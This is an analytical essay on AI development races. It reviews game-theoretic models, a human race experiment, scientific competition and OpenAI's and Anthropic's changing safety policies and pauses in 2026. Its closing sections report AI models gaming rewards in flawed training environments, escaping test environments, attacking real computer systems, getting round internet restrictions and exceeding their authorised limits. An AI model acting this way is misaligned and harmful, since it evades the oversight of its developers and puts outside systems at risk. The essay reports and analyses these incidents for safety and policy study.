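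More decisive races, in which small advantages matter more, are usually more dangerous because a small sacrifice of safety raises the chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also determines whether openness about capability helps. In an example with enmity of 0.9, knowing the rival's capability makes the race safer when decisiveness (m) is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is higher. States that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while states that learn they are close cut corners on safety drastically. The second effect is larger only when decisiveness is high.

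Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with Cold War history. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were making missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed it was far behind. America built missiles in a hurry. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, and by 1965 America had over 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that an honest and credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the race. The launch of the Sputnik satellite, by contrast, set off a space race because it showed publicly that the two countries were close.

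These cases help explain the mechanism, but they are a weak test of it. The authors chose them, and the missile example is mostly about how many weapons each side built, while the model is about how carefully states develop a new weapon.

Several assessments have put American and Chinese AI systems close together, and companies advertise their benchmark scores. If the formal model is right and AI turns out to be as decisive as Aschenbrenner expects, the two countries are in the kind of race where knowing each other's capabilities does the most harm. If leads are as fragile as Bauschard thinks, publishing capabilities is more likely to help. Emery-Xu and his co-authors add that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress can itself raise the danger, because states act on how decisive they believe the race to be.

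### When competitors share the risk

In Armstrong's model and the basic version of Emery-Xu's, only the winner can cause a disaster. That is unrealistic if every developer is testing dangerous systems during the race. Emery-Xu and his co-authors also tried a version in which the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster too. Both sides cut safety further in that version, because a state that takes precautions gets only part of the benefit and the rest goes to its rival.

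*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies the same idea to three AI companies. The race begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides what share of its compute to spend on making models more capable. A company that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but any of the three can cause a catastrophe that wipes out what they all stand to gain.

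Delay helps in this model because safety researchers learn more before each new level of capability arrives. Gan asks how much one more month of delay would have to reduce the total hazard (the monthly risk of catastrophe, added up over the race) before it was worth accepting. With his baseline numbers, the answer for a racing company has three parts:

- 0.25 percentage points because it would rather have its profits sooner.
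- 0.5 points because it bears only a third of the hazard that its own speed creates.
- 7.5 points because finishing earlier takes the prize away from its competitors.

That adds up to about 8.3 points. A rule that slowed all three companies equally would leave only the first part, 0.25 points, so the companies would accept far more delay. In Gan's example, racing companies finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that is best for them jointly, they finish in 69 months with a 6% chance. That rule nearly halts capability research, allowing it only 0.06% of compute.

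If only one company slowed to that pace, the other two would still spend 35% of their compute on research, down from 50%. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%, a reduction 27% as large as the one the common rule achieves. This fits Karnofsky's argument that one careful company stepping back would accomplish little.

The companies in Gan's model also engage in risk compensation, but not enough to cancel the benefit of safety spending. If every company raised its safety spending from 5% of compute to 25%, they would also put more into capability research, but the chance of catastrophe would still fall from 75% to about 54%. With the same safety spending and a common limit on speed, the chance would be about 4%.

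Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, but it doesn't limit their speed. Gan concludes that the accord could reduce the danger without slowing the race. The model doesn't account for how well the auditors would do their work, so it can't show how large the reduction would be.

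The precise percentages deserve little weight, but the finding that a common rule reduces the risk much more than one company's restraint is more believable. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which described them as judgements, and then adjusted the value of finishing early until companies chose to spend half their compute on research. When the chance of catastrophe starts at 25%, the common rule reduces it to 3.8%, and competition for the prize explains less of the difference.

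More competitors usually make these races more dangerous. Gan's baseline gives a 53% chance of catastrophe with two companies and 81% with four, assuming that adding a company doesn't by itself raise the total hazard. Armstrong and his co-authors also found that extra teams add danger in most cases. The exception is a race in which each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. Only weak teams are reckless in such a race, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

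In Gan's model, if every company published all its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and the companies would slow to the pace of the common rule without being forced to. Real companies publish late and keep some findings back. Foreign rivals would also read the published findings, which a competition-minded government would object to, and Gan leaves this out of the model.

Gan also summarises a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two companies choose how fast to advance towards a safety threshold that rises over time. They can keep racing forever when the shared risk is low, but not when it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. In a long relationship, competitors who have agreed to go slowly need to see each other's progress to know whether the agreement is holding. The finding that ignorance is safest is compatible with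 this because it applies to a single contest with no agreement, where learning that a rival is close is a reason to cut corners.

### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

Katzke and Futerman argued that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Roussel and colleagues built a model in which either can occur, depending on how bad a catastrophe would be and how far apart the rivals are.

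In the model, two states each choose whether to pause or race towards superintelligence. A state that races gets an advantage, but if it wins there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure based on expert surveys. A safe win is worth 1. In the most hostile version of the model, a safe loss is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −C, so C = 2 means that a catastrophe is twice as far below a safe loss as a safe win is above it. The table shows what happens in that version when technological uncertainty is low.

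| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Rivals level | One state ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Both pause or both race, depending on trust | Leader pauses and laggard races |
| 5 | Both pause or both race, depending on trust | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

For level rivals, the situation is a prisoner's dilemma if C is below about 1.6. Both would prefer a mutual pause, but each does better by racing whatever the other does. Between about 1.6 and 8.9, it is a trust dilemma. Above about 8.9, each state pauses even if its rival races.

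A lead makes the leader more willing to pause but the laggard less willing. When the cost is 2, level rivals could agree to pause if they trusted each other, but a laggard that was 0.2 behind would race while the leader paused. When the cost is 5, a lead removes the need for trust, because the leader will pause whatever the laggard does, and the laggard is frightened enough to follow. So an American lead would help bring about a mutual pause only if China's leaders were also quite worried about losing control of AI.

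In Roussel and his co-authors' model, a catastrophe can cost more than winning is worth, which they present as an advance on Armstrong's model. The difference is smaller than it looks, because only the relative size of the losses affects what a state does, and enmity already measures that. If winning is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 0, a catastrophe cost of 1.6 is equivalent to enmity of about 0.38, and a cost of 8.9 to enmity of about 0.10. The main difference between the models is that Roussel's states can only pause or race, while Armstrong's teams can choose any level of safety in between.

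The authors also argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful, which would make a moratorium more realistic. They cite public polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England and President Biden's executive order on AI. This evidence is selective, since Trump later rescinded that order. Opinion may still be growing more cautious, though policy has moved in both directions.

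RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2026) also models a race between states. According to Roussel and his co-authors, it combines the prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma in one framework, which accounts for what states earn from AI along the way, what they believe about its costs and when they expect AGI to arrive. The earnings matter because a country that pauses gives up useful products as well as a chance of winning.

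A state can also offer its rival a deal. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) modelled a leader that shares some of its discoveries if a laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology. They compare this to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that give up nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power. When winning is very valuable, the deal works only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too small nor too large.

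Simply paying the laggard would often fail, because once the leader was far enough ahead it would have no reason to keep paying, and the laggard would foresee this and refuse. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again if the leader breaks its word. Stafford and Trager found that such a bargain can survive imperfect monitoring, but they assume that both sides can tell how much research a given discovery is worth. For someone in the competition frame, the bargain also has a major drawback, because it holds only as long as the rival remains a threat.

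### Which assumptions matter, and which could researchers measure?

Much of the disagreement about how useful a lead is stems from disagreement about how long safety takes. In Armstrong's model, a lead of 1 equals the advantage a team would gain by dropping all its precautions. Suppose full precautions would add 40 months to a project and the leader is 4 months ahead. Its lead is then 0.1, and with enmity of 0.5 it can maintain a safety level of only 0.2. If full precautions took 5 months, the same 4 months would be a lead of 0.8, and the leader could maintain complete safety. Lifland and Amodei disagree in a similar way about how much time safety requires.

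Researchers already estimate leads in months. Companies could also record how many weeks their safety tests add to a release and how much compute they use for safety. Those records would show roughly how much time and compute they would save by skipping precautions, but only the precautions that exist today. If controlling superintelligence requires methods nobody has invented, we can only guess how much time they would add.

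The value of delay also depends on whether researchers use the time to make AI safer, as Gan assumes they do. If researchers learned nothing about safety, delay in his model would only prolong exposure to dangerous systems, and even a common rule would give companies no reason to slow down. Researchers could check whether known problems become rarer when a company spends longer on a model. For misalignment, the results would be hard to trust because frontier models can often detect tests.

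Decisiveness is partly measurable for companies, because sales data can show how many customers stay with the first company to offer a new capability and how many leave when a competitor catches up. States provide almost no comparable data, since no country has yet turned a small lead in AI into a lasting advantage. Emery-Xu and his co-authors admit that decisiveness is hard to quantify and suggest judging it by how confident scientists and officials sound about rapid progress, which at least captures the beliefs that states act on.

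The models also treat each state as a single actor that calculates its interests correctly. Roussel and his co-authors point out that governments contain people with their own aims, such as a president who wants results before the next election. A country might therefore race even when its long-term interests favour a pause. Historians and political scientists can study how governments made such decisions in the past, but not precisely enough to put the findings into an equation.

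Enmity is probably the hardest parameter to measure. In most models, both sides have equal enmity, but the American and Chinese governments may have quite different fears. Asking them wouldn't settle the question, because a laggard has a reason to understate its enmity. If the leader believed the laggard, it would take more precautions and become easier to overtake.

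## Do people in a race take more risks when they fall behind?

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people behave in a simple AI race. Before collecting any data, they preregistered the predictions that people would play more safely when recklessness was more likely to lose them their winnings, and that people's general taste for gambling would affect how safely they played. The data supported neither prediction. The finding in the paper's title comes from analyses they chose after seeing those results.

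The argument about leads depends partly on whether people in a race take more risks when they fall behind, because the model by Stafford and colleagues suggests that a state slightly behind may be reckless.

### How the experiment worked

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited pairs of players through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each player acted as a company racing a competitor to develop a technology. In every round, both players chose at the same time between a Safe move, which took them 1 step forward, and an Unsafe move, which took them 1.5 steps. They could see each other's past moves, earnings, risk and position. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one, so nobody knew which round would be the last.

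The player with the most steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. Players also earned a few points each round, always more for an Unsafe move than a Safe one. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race, and this risk rose with the share of rounds they had played Unsafe. If the maximum risk was 60%, a winner who had played Unsafe in every round had a 60% chance of a setback, and one who had played Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance. Different pairs played with a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, and the other rules stayed the same.

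Playing Unsafe was more tempting than those percentages suggest, because one extra Unsafe move is enough to win. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the opponent always plays Safe. A player who plays Unsafe once wins by half a step. Even with a maximum risk of 90%, that player's chance of a setback is only 10%, so they can expect about 99 points. Playing Safe throughout would give them a tie and 59 points.

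The main regressions cover 338 participants in 172 pairs, from the second round onwards. Participants played Unsafe 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%. Before the race, each participant had chosen one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to a coin flip for either 2 or 70 points. That choice didn't predict how often they played Unsafe.

The researchers added the 10% group later, after noticing that people weren't behaving as their original model predicted. This group played Unsafe 64% of the time. One caption in the paper reverses the difference, but the summary figures are clear. People may respond to a large change in risk, but the evidence is weak. The difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison but not in the regressions, which adjust for age, sex, nationality and taste for gambling. The researchers also ran the three risk levels on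 different dates. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and only 23% of the 60% group, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

### What the later analyses found

Players' clearest tendency was to match their opponents. In the fullest model, when the players were level and a player's own last move had been Safe, the odds of playing Unsafe in the next round were about 1.8 times as high after an opponent's Unsafe move as after a Safe one (coefficient 0.607). Someone who would otherwise play Unsafe half the time would do so about 65% of the time.

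The effect of race position was weaker and depended on how the researchers analysed the data. The table shows how much each factor multiplied the odds of an Unsafe move, so a number below 1 means the move became less likely. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level. In the last three rows, the figures for position apply when both players had just played Safe.

| Analysis | Opponent just played Unsafe | Each step behind |
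|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 2.4* | 0.90 |
| Simple model, adjusting for the player's first move | 2.3* | 0.94 |
| Model in which the factors can affect each other | 1.9* | 1.27 |
| The same, adjusting for the player's first move | 1.8* | 1.34* |
| Preregistered model | 1.3 | 1.33 |

Players who fell behind took more risks in three of the five analyses, but only one result was statistically significant, and only barely (p = 0.048). Even in that analysis, players whose last move had been Unsafe were more likely to play Unsafe again if they were ahead.

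The effect of falling behind is unclear partly because a player can get ahead only by making more Unsafe moves than the opponent. Leaders have therefore taken more risks so far and may simply be bolder, which could hide a real tendency to take risks after falling behind. When the researchers adjust for a player's first move, which removes some of the difference in boldness, the estimated effect of falling behind gets larger. They could test the idea properly by giving randomly chosen players a head start.

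The tendency to match an opponent is better supported, but it narrowly misses significance in the preregistered model. That model accounts for some pairs playing Unsafe more than others throughout, which may hide part of the players' influence on each other. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that none of these figures isolates the effect of one move on the next, because each choice depends on everything earlier in the race.

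The title therefore claims too much. "Drives" implies a cause, but the experiment didn't randomly decide who fell behind. Preregistration is also meant to guard against results like the one about position, because researchers who try many analyses after seeing their data will sometimes find one that passes the 5% threshold by luck. Fernández Domingos and Han say openly that these analyses were exploratory. A title about people matching their opponents' risks would have fitted the results better.

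It is still plausible that falling behind makes people take more risks. Fernández Domingos and Han cite earlier contest experiments in which people often took greater risks when they had little chance of winning, though the effect varied with the rules and the players.

### A private setback is not a shared disaster

In this game, only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, and it hurt only that player, whereas losing control of a dangerous AI system could hurt everyone.

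A reckless player in the experiment bore all of the added risk, whereas a real developer would bear only part of it, as in Gan's model. Real developers might therefore take more risks than the volunteers did. But the volunteers could lose at most a little over £2, and people might be far more careful if they thought a mistake could kill them.

The game also let players avoid risk by staying in second place. In the researchers' model of the game, the best strategy at a maximum risk of 90% is to start with a Safe move and then copy the opponent. Against someone who always plays Unsafe, a player using this strategy stays half a step behind for the whole race and collects the small payments for each round while the opponent takes all the risk. No country could protect itself from misaligned superintelligence by finishing second, so the choices of players who fell behind in this game are weak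 evidence of what a laggard would do if everyone shared the danger.

### Evidence from a real scientific race

Volunteers playing for £2 may also behave differently from professionals with careers at stake. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studies structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and compete to publish first. They usually grow crystals of a protein, fire X-rays at them and fit a model of the protein to the resulting pattern. Spending longer on the crystals or the model can improve the result, but a rival may publish in the meantime.

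The biologists deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that records when teams reached certain stages of a project. Hill and Stein counted a protein as contested if teams were working on identical or nearly identical structures at the same time. To measure quality, they combined three technical scores, including how fine a detail the X-ray data can show. The archive calculates or checks the scores, so scientists can't inflate them.

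Hill and Stein expected the most important proteins to attract the most competition and therefore the most hurried work. They estimated each protein's importance by predicting how many citations its structure would receive, using only facts available before the project began, such as the number of earlier papers about it. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of this ranking with proteins at the 10th.

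The important proteins were 4 percentage points more likely to be in a race, an increase of 60% from a low base. Scientists finished these proteins' structures more than two months sooner, and the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If quality followed a bell curve, a typical structure from the important group would be worse than about three quarters of those from the other group.

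The 0.7 figure compares important proteins with unimportant ones, so it doesn't directly measure the effect of having a rival. Important proteins might be harder to work on, but adjusting for complexity barely changed the result. Hill and Stein also looked at government-funded groups whose job was to map a wide variety of proteins, and who cared less about publishing first. Among these groups, quality fell less as importance rose, as one would expect if competition caused the haste. The 2024 working-paper version of *Race to the Bottom* adds that human proteins are slightly less complex than others on average but attract more competition, and scientists' work on them was over 0.2 standard deviations worse.

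Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with researchers in several sciences, randomly varying how much competition a project seemed to face. Researchers who expected strong competition chose to work faster and do fewer quality checks. Survey answers may differ from behaviour in a laboratory, but because the variation was random, the result is good evidence that competition itself has an effect.

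Altogether, this evidence that competition makes skilled people less careful is much stronger than the AI experiment's. But we can't learn much from it about the effect of falling behind, because competing biologists usually can't see each other's progress, and in Hill and Stein's model no scientist knows whether she is ahead.

Losing a race to a discovery isn't ruinous for biologists. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams beaten to a discovery were only 2.6% less likely to publish. Scientists still cut corners, and the theory predicts more haste as the gap between winning and losing grows. Companies and governments that expect the winner of an AI race to get almost all the rewards would therefore have a stronger reason to hurry than biologists do.

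But a poor protein structure is imprecise rather than dangerous, and other scientists can redo it. Later teams recovered most of the lost quality, which Hill and Stein estimate has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. The study can't show whether the same scientists would have rushed if a mistake could have caused a disaster. AI companies can also correct many faults after release, so the comparison with protein research fits ordinary defects better than loss of control.

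### What players do in AI strategy games

The volunteers and the biologists could respond to a rival only by working faster or less carefully. States can also steal, sign treaties or go to war, and players can try these options in Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI. Usually, 8 to 12 players form four teams that represent the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. Each turn, a team divides up its research effort and chooses up to two other actions, some of which it can keep secret. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what three facilitators learned from 43 games played between 2020 and 2024.

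Company teams often spent a lot of time telling governments how important safety was, and then neglected it themselves. The teams closest to building the most advanced AI tended to leave safety research until the end or try to get governments to pay for it. No team delayed deployment because of immediate safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. This is striking because many players worked in AI development or governance, or were training to.

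In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from deploying its AI. The facilitators thought these players felt justified because a rival's AI could threaten their country's independence. Katzke and Futerman warned about this kind of attack. It is a different danger from cutting corners on safety, and more careful work by the leader would not remove it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to think that a good outcome would often require an agreement guaranteeing both countries' autonomy.

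The rules encourage some of this behaviour. The designers made AI progress faster than they expected in reality, though they later found the game's pace surprisingly accurate. They also intended companies to race ahead of any government that didn't act early. The teams' victory conditions include building up military or cyber power, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the game as implicitly zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain tends to be another's loss. In some games with a treaty, the facilitator privately asked each team whether it wanted to cheat, which may have given players the idea.

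The ending probably also affected how much risk teams took, because they often reached the most advanced AI on the final turn, when waiting would have left them no later chance to win. A real company and its customers would still be there after a three-month delay to a release. In the game, a roll of the dice also usually decided whether the AI was safe, and nobody was hurt if it wasn't.

The three facilitators also helped design the game and co-wrote the paper. They had filled in written reports on only 17 of the 43 games, so their conclusions rest partly on memory, and they wrote "quite a few" instead of giving a count. They noticed that pausing early or coordinating between states often led to better endings, but facilitators decide the results of many of the players' actions, so those endings partly reflect what the facilitators already believed.

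Readers should be particularly cautious about how the games portray China. Players representing China usually took safety at least as seriously as those representing the United States, and the facilitators became more accepting of the idea of China winning. But most games took place in Britain, other parts of Europe or the United States, and the players were mainly Americans and Europeans acting out their own ideas about Chinese leaders. The games are more useful for finding possibilities that planners might overlook, such as a late theft of model weights that wipes out years of work, than for estimating how likely any of them is.

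### From players to laboratories and states

More than one person is usually involved when an AI company decides to skip a safety test. Engineers can object, lawyers can warn of lawsuits, and investors can push for an earlier release. An organisation might therefore be more cautious than a volunteer deciding alone, or less cautious if nobody in it feels responsible for the risk. Experiments with teams as the decision-makers could show which is more common, at least on a small scale.

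Real competitors also see much less of each other than the volunteers did. If developers match the risks that their rivals take, they can only match what they see or imagine, so a company that tests its models carefully but in private gives its rivals no example to follow. This is speculation, but researchers could test it by hiding some players' moves. They could also have both players lose their winnings after a setback, which would make the game more like the danger people worry about with AI.

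Even a much better experiment couldn't settle how the American or Chinese government would react to falling behind. Researchers can recruit hundreds of volunteers and compare thousands of proteins, but only a few states are near the frontier of AI, and nobody can randomly assign them to lead or follow. For companies, more direct evidence comes from how they have changed their safety measures as competition has increased.

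## Have AI companies weakened safety measures because of competition?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both loosened written safety commitments since 2024, and both cited rivals when they did. Both also slowed parts of their work in 2026. It is harder to establish that rivalry caused them to loosen their commitments, because a company can relax a rule for undisclosed reasons or blame competitors for a change it already wanted to make.

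### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's policy for its most dangerous models, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI must have safeguards ready before it releases a model at the High level. At the Critical level, it needs safeguards during development too, and must halt development until it has specified them.

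Under the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI revised in April 2025, the company "may adjust" its own requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

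A reasonable argument for the clause is that withholding a dangerous capability protects fewer people once it is available elsewhere, as Commey's model of open weights also implies. But the clause could let the least careful company lower the standard for the others. Suppose three companies have safeguards that score 8 out of 10, and a fourth releases a dangerous model with safeguards that score 3. Each of the three could drop to 4 and still be more protective than the fourth. The main protection against this is OpenAI's promise not to raise the overall risk, but OpenAI would judge for itself whether it was keeping that promise.

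OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its August and September 2026 posts about Astra, its latest flagship model. It had promised to announce any adjustment, so the omission is some evidence that it has not used the clause.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped its pledge not to train or release models without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. The new version separated the measures Anthropic would take regardless of competitors from those it recommended to the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if one company paused while others pressed on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for, so by its own account it gave up the pledge because of a situation it expected.

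Anthropic still makes two firm promises to delay, both concerning highly capable models, which it roughly defines as able to compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

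Neither promise applies to a close race in which one rival is careless or secretive. In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, competitors take the greatest risks when they are nearly level. Anthropic has therefore promised to delay only in the situations where delay is easiest.

Competition played a part in Anthropic's decision to ease its safety restrictions. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports a company statement citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

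On its website, however, Anthropic (2026) gave reasons besides rivalry. It said that tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act, and that the political climate had turned against regulation. It also said that the old policy's higher levels called for safeguards that one company might be unable to achieve alone. Its example was a security standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers. RAND had described this standard as "currently not possible".

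That last problem would have existed even without rivals. A company alone at the frontier would still have been unable to meet the standard, and would have had to choose between a long pause and rewriting its rules. Rivals greatly increase what a company loses by pausing. Competition and the inability to meet the standard probably worked together, and it is unclear from Anthropic's statements how much each one mattered.

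The new policy changed Anthropic's promises for the future more than its practices at the time. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, researchers at GovAI, a research institute, point out that the company did not lower any existing safeguards, although their first reaction to the update was rather negative. Later revisions added some oversight. In April, Anthropic gave the trust that helps govern it the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, however, wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had abandoned its experiment in restricting itself voluntarily.

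### Loosening that nobody blamed on rivals

Anthropic had relaxed its policy before, citing practical reasons in the changelog. In the table, ASL-3 is Anthropic's term for a stricter set of safeguards that it applies to more dangerous models.

| Date | What Anthropic changed | The reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | It would fully reassess a model after six months of accumulated improvements instead of three | Frequent tests were crowding out thorough ones |
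| March 2025 | It dropped a promise to define the tests for the next danger level by the time it built models at the current one | Dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels |
| May 2025 | Its ASL-3 security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders | The threats it was guarding against did not require it |

OpenAI also narrowed its framework for a reason unrelated to rivals. In April 2025 it removed the risk of AI-driven persuasion from the framework and said it would handle that risk through other policies, such as limits on using its tools for political campaigning.

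These explanations are plausible, but companies have a motive to give reasons that sound respectable. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in the same month that it first applied ASL-3 safeguards, when a narrower standard would have been easier to meet. Either pressure to release a model or a reassessment of the threats would explain that timing. Rivalry can influence a decision without anyone mentioning it, but companies also change rules that have worked badly.

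### Shorter testing

A change in how long a company tests its models would be better evidence of its conduct than a change in its promises. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, which it released in 2023.

OpenAI's framework gives a reason other than competition for using automated tests. Advances in reasoning let the company improve models without as much new training, so it releases them more often and needs tests that can keep up. The company planned to supplement these tests with occasional deeper investigations.

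A shorter review may or may not be weaker. A company that tests six models a year for a month each does as much testing as one that tests a single model for six months, and automation lets it check more in each month. But automated tests are best at finding problems that people already know to look for. OpenAI explained why it can release models more often, but not why it chooses to. Competition for customers is an obvious possible reason, but so is wanting to give existing customers a better product.

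### The pauses of 2026

Both companies voluntarily paused some of their training within six months of Anthropic's February decision, which Transformer, a publication about AI, had covered under the headline *The end of voluntary pauses*.

OpenAI stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. It disclosed the pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and said that it covered the company's latest models intended for release. Fortune (2026) noted that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026).

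On 7 August, OpenAI separately announced that it could not rule out Critical cyberattack capabilities in its Astra model, and that it would hold back development until it had the right safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's framework required this. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI was following a rule it had written in advance, even though the same framework contained the clause about rivals.

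OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also reported that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as running the models being monitored. In the formal models, safety measures always use up resources in this way, but developers rarely publish how much.

On 31 August, Anthropic described its own pauses in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning. Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had said that its guardrails prevented the sort of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Its own pause was probably under way by then. A company that wants customers to see it as more careful than its rivals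 has a reason to play down its need to pause.

Both companies took most of these steps after their models attacked real computer systems during tests. Another incident could have driven away customers or brought new regulation, so even a company that cared only about winning might have paused. The pauses are good evidence that companies will slow down once a danger is visible and embarrassing, but weaker evidence that they will do so beforehand.

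Some of Anthropic's earlier steps fit the more optimistic view. In February 2026, the month it dropped its pledge, it threw away three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after seeing signs that the model was gaming its rewards. For about a month starting in April, it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains models. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Anthropic took these steps before anyone had noticed the incidents. The only account of these decisions comes from Anthropic, which published it when it needed to defend its record.

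The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models in late September, after an agent got round internet restrictions during a training run. Days later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. A company gives up more by shelving a finished product than by postponing an experiment, so this is the hardest of the 2026 decisions to reconcile with a simple race to the bottom.

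The earlier delay to Astra seems to have been short. OpenAI released it on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the slowdown. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company built it with its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 specialised chips. OpenAI may have used the time well. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face attack, its previous model, running without its usual safeguards, tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did. But OpenAI designed and ran the tests itself, and Astra may have recognised them as tests.

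Sam Altman later wrote that slowing internal development had put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed by the Free Press Journal. If he is right, a company that slows down does lose ground to its competitors, as the formal models assume. But OpenAI slowed down anyway, so competitive pressure was not the only influence on its decision. Altman also benefits from describing his company's caution as a sacrifice, and his claim would be easier to judge with a figure, such as the number of customers or months of progress lost.

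### Did haste cause the incidents?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic blamed pressure from rivals in its posts about the incidents, which is unsurprising because admitting it would have invited lawsuits and regulation. They mostly blamed weak security and misaligned models. OpenAI had not been monitoring every training run in which models used tools. Anthropic had relied largely on a single layer of protection in its tests, and an outside partner had mistakenly left the models connected to the internet.

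Anthropic's August post contains the nearest thing to an admission of haste. By spring 2026, the company was producing training environments "faster than our systems could vet them". Some had flaws that let a model earn its reward by cheating. During the April freeze, the company found problems in over 10% of the environments it was using. Its reviewers had also wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about them, so faulty environments stayed in use longer.

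Anthropic then tested whether such flaws could produce the behaviour seen in the incidents. It deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that it knew models could cheat in. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The same model before this training, and several of the company's public models, misbehaved less. Anthropic suspected that the flaws it had failed to remove contributed to the real incidents.

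Fast production may therefore have led to unchecked environments, which taught models to cheat and eventually led them to attack real systems. The experiment supports the link between learning to cheat and attacking, but it does not show that the incidents happened this way. Anthropic's later, more thorough inquiry suggests a more complicated explanation. It found that the models pursued their tasks recklessly and explained away evidence that they were on the real internet. The researchers could not trace the second fault to a single cause, and it did not become more common during training, which suggests that the environments did not directly reward it. Anthropic also agreed to give METR, an organisation that tests AI models, wide access for an independent investigation.

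Even if fast production did contribute, that wouldn't show that competition caused the speed. Anthropic might have wanted better models just as quickly without rivals. People also hurry for reasons unrelated to competition. In July, the company rushed its first search for incidents because it wanted to disclose them promptly. It missed one from January and too readily accepted the models' claims that they believed they were in a simulation.

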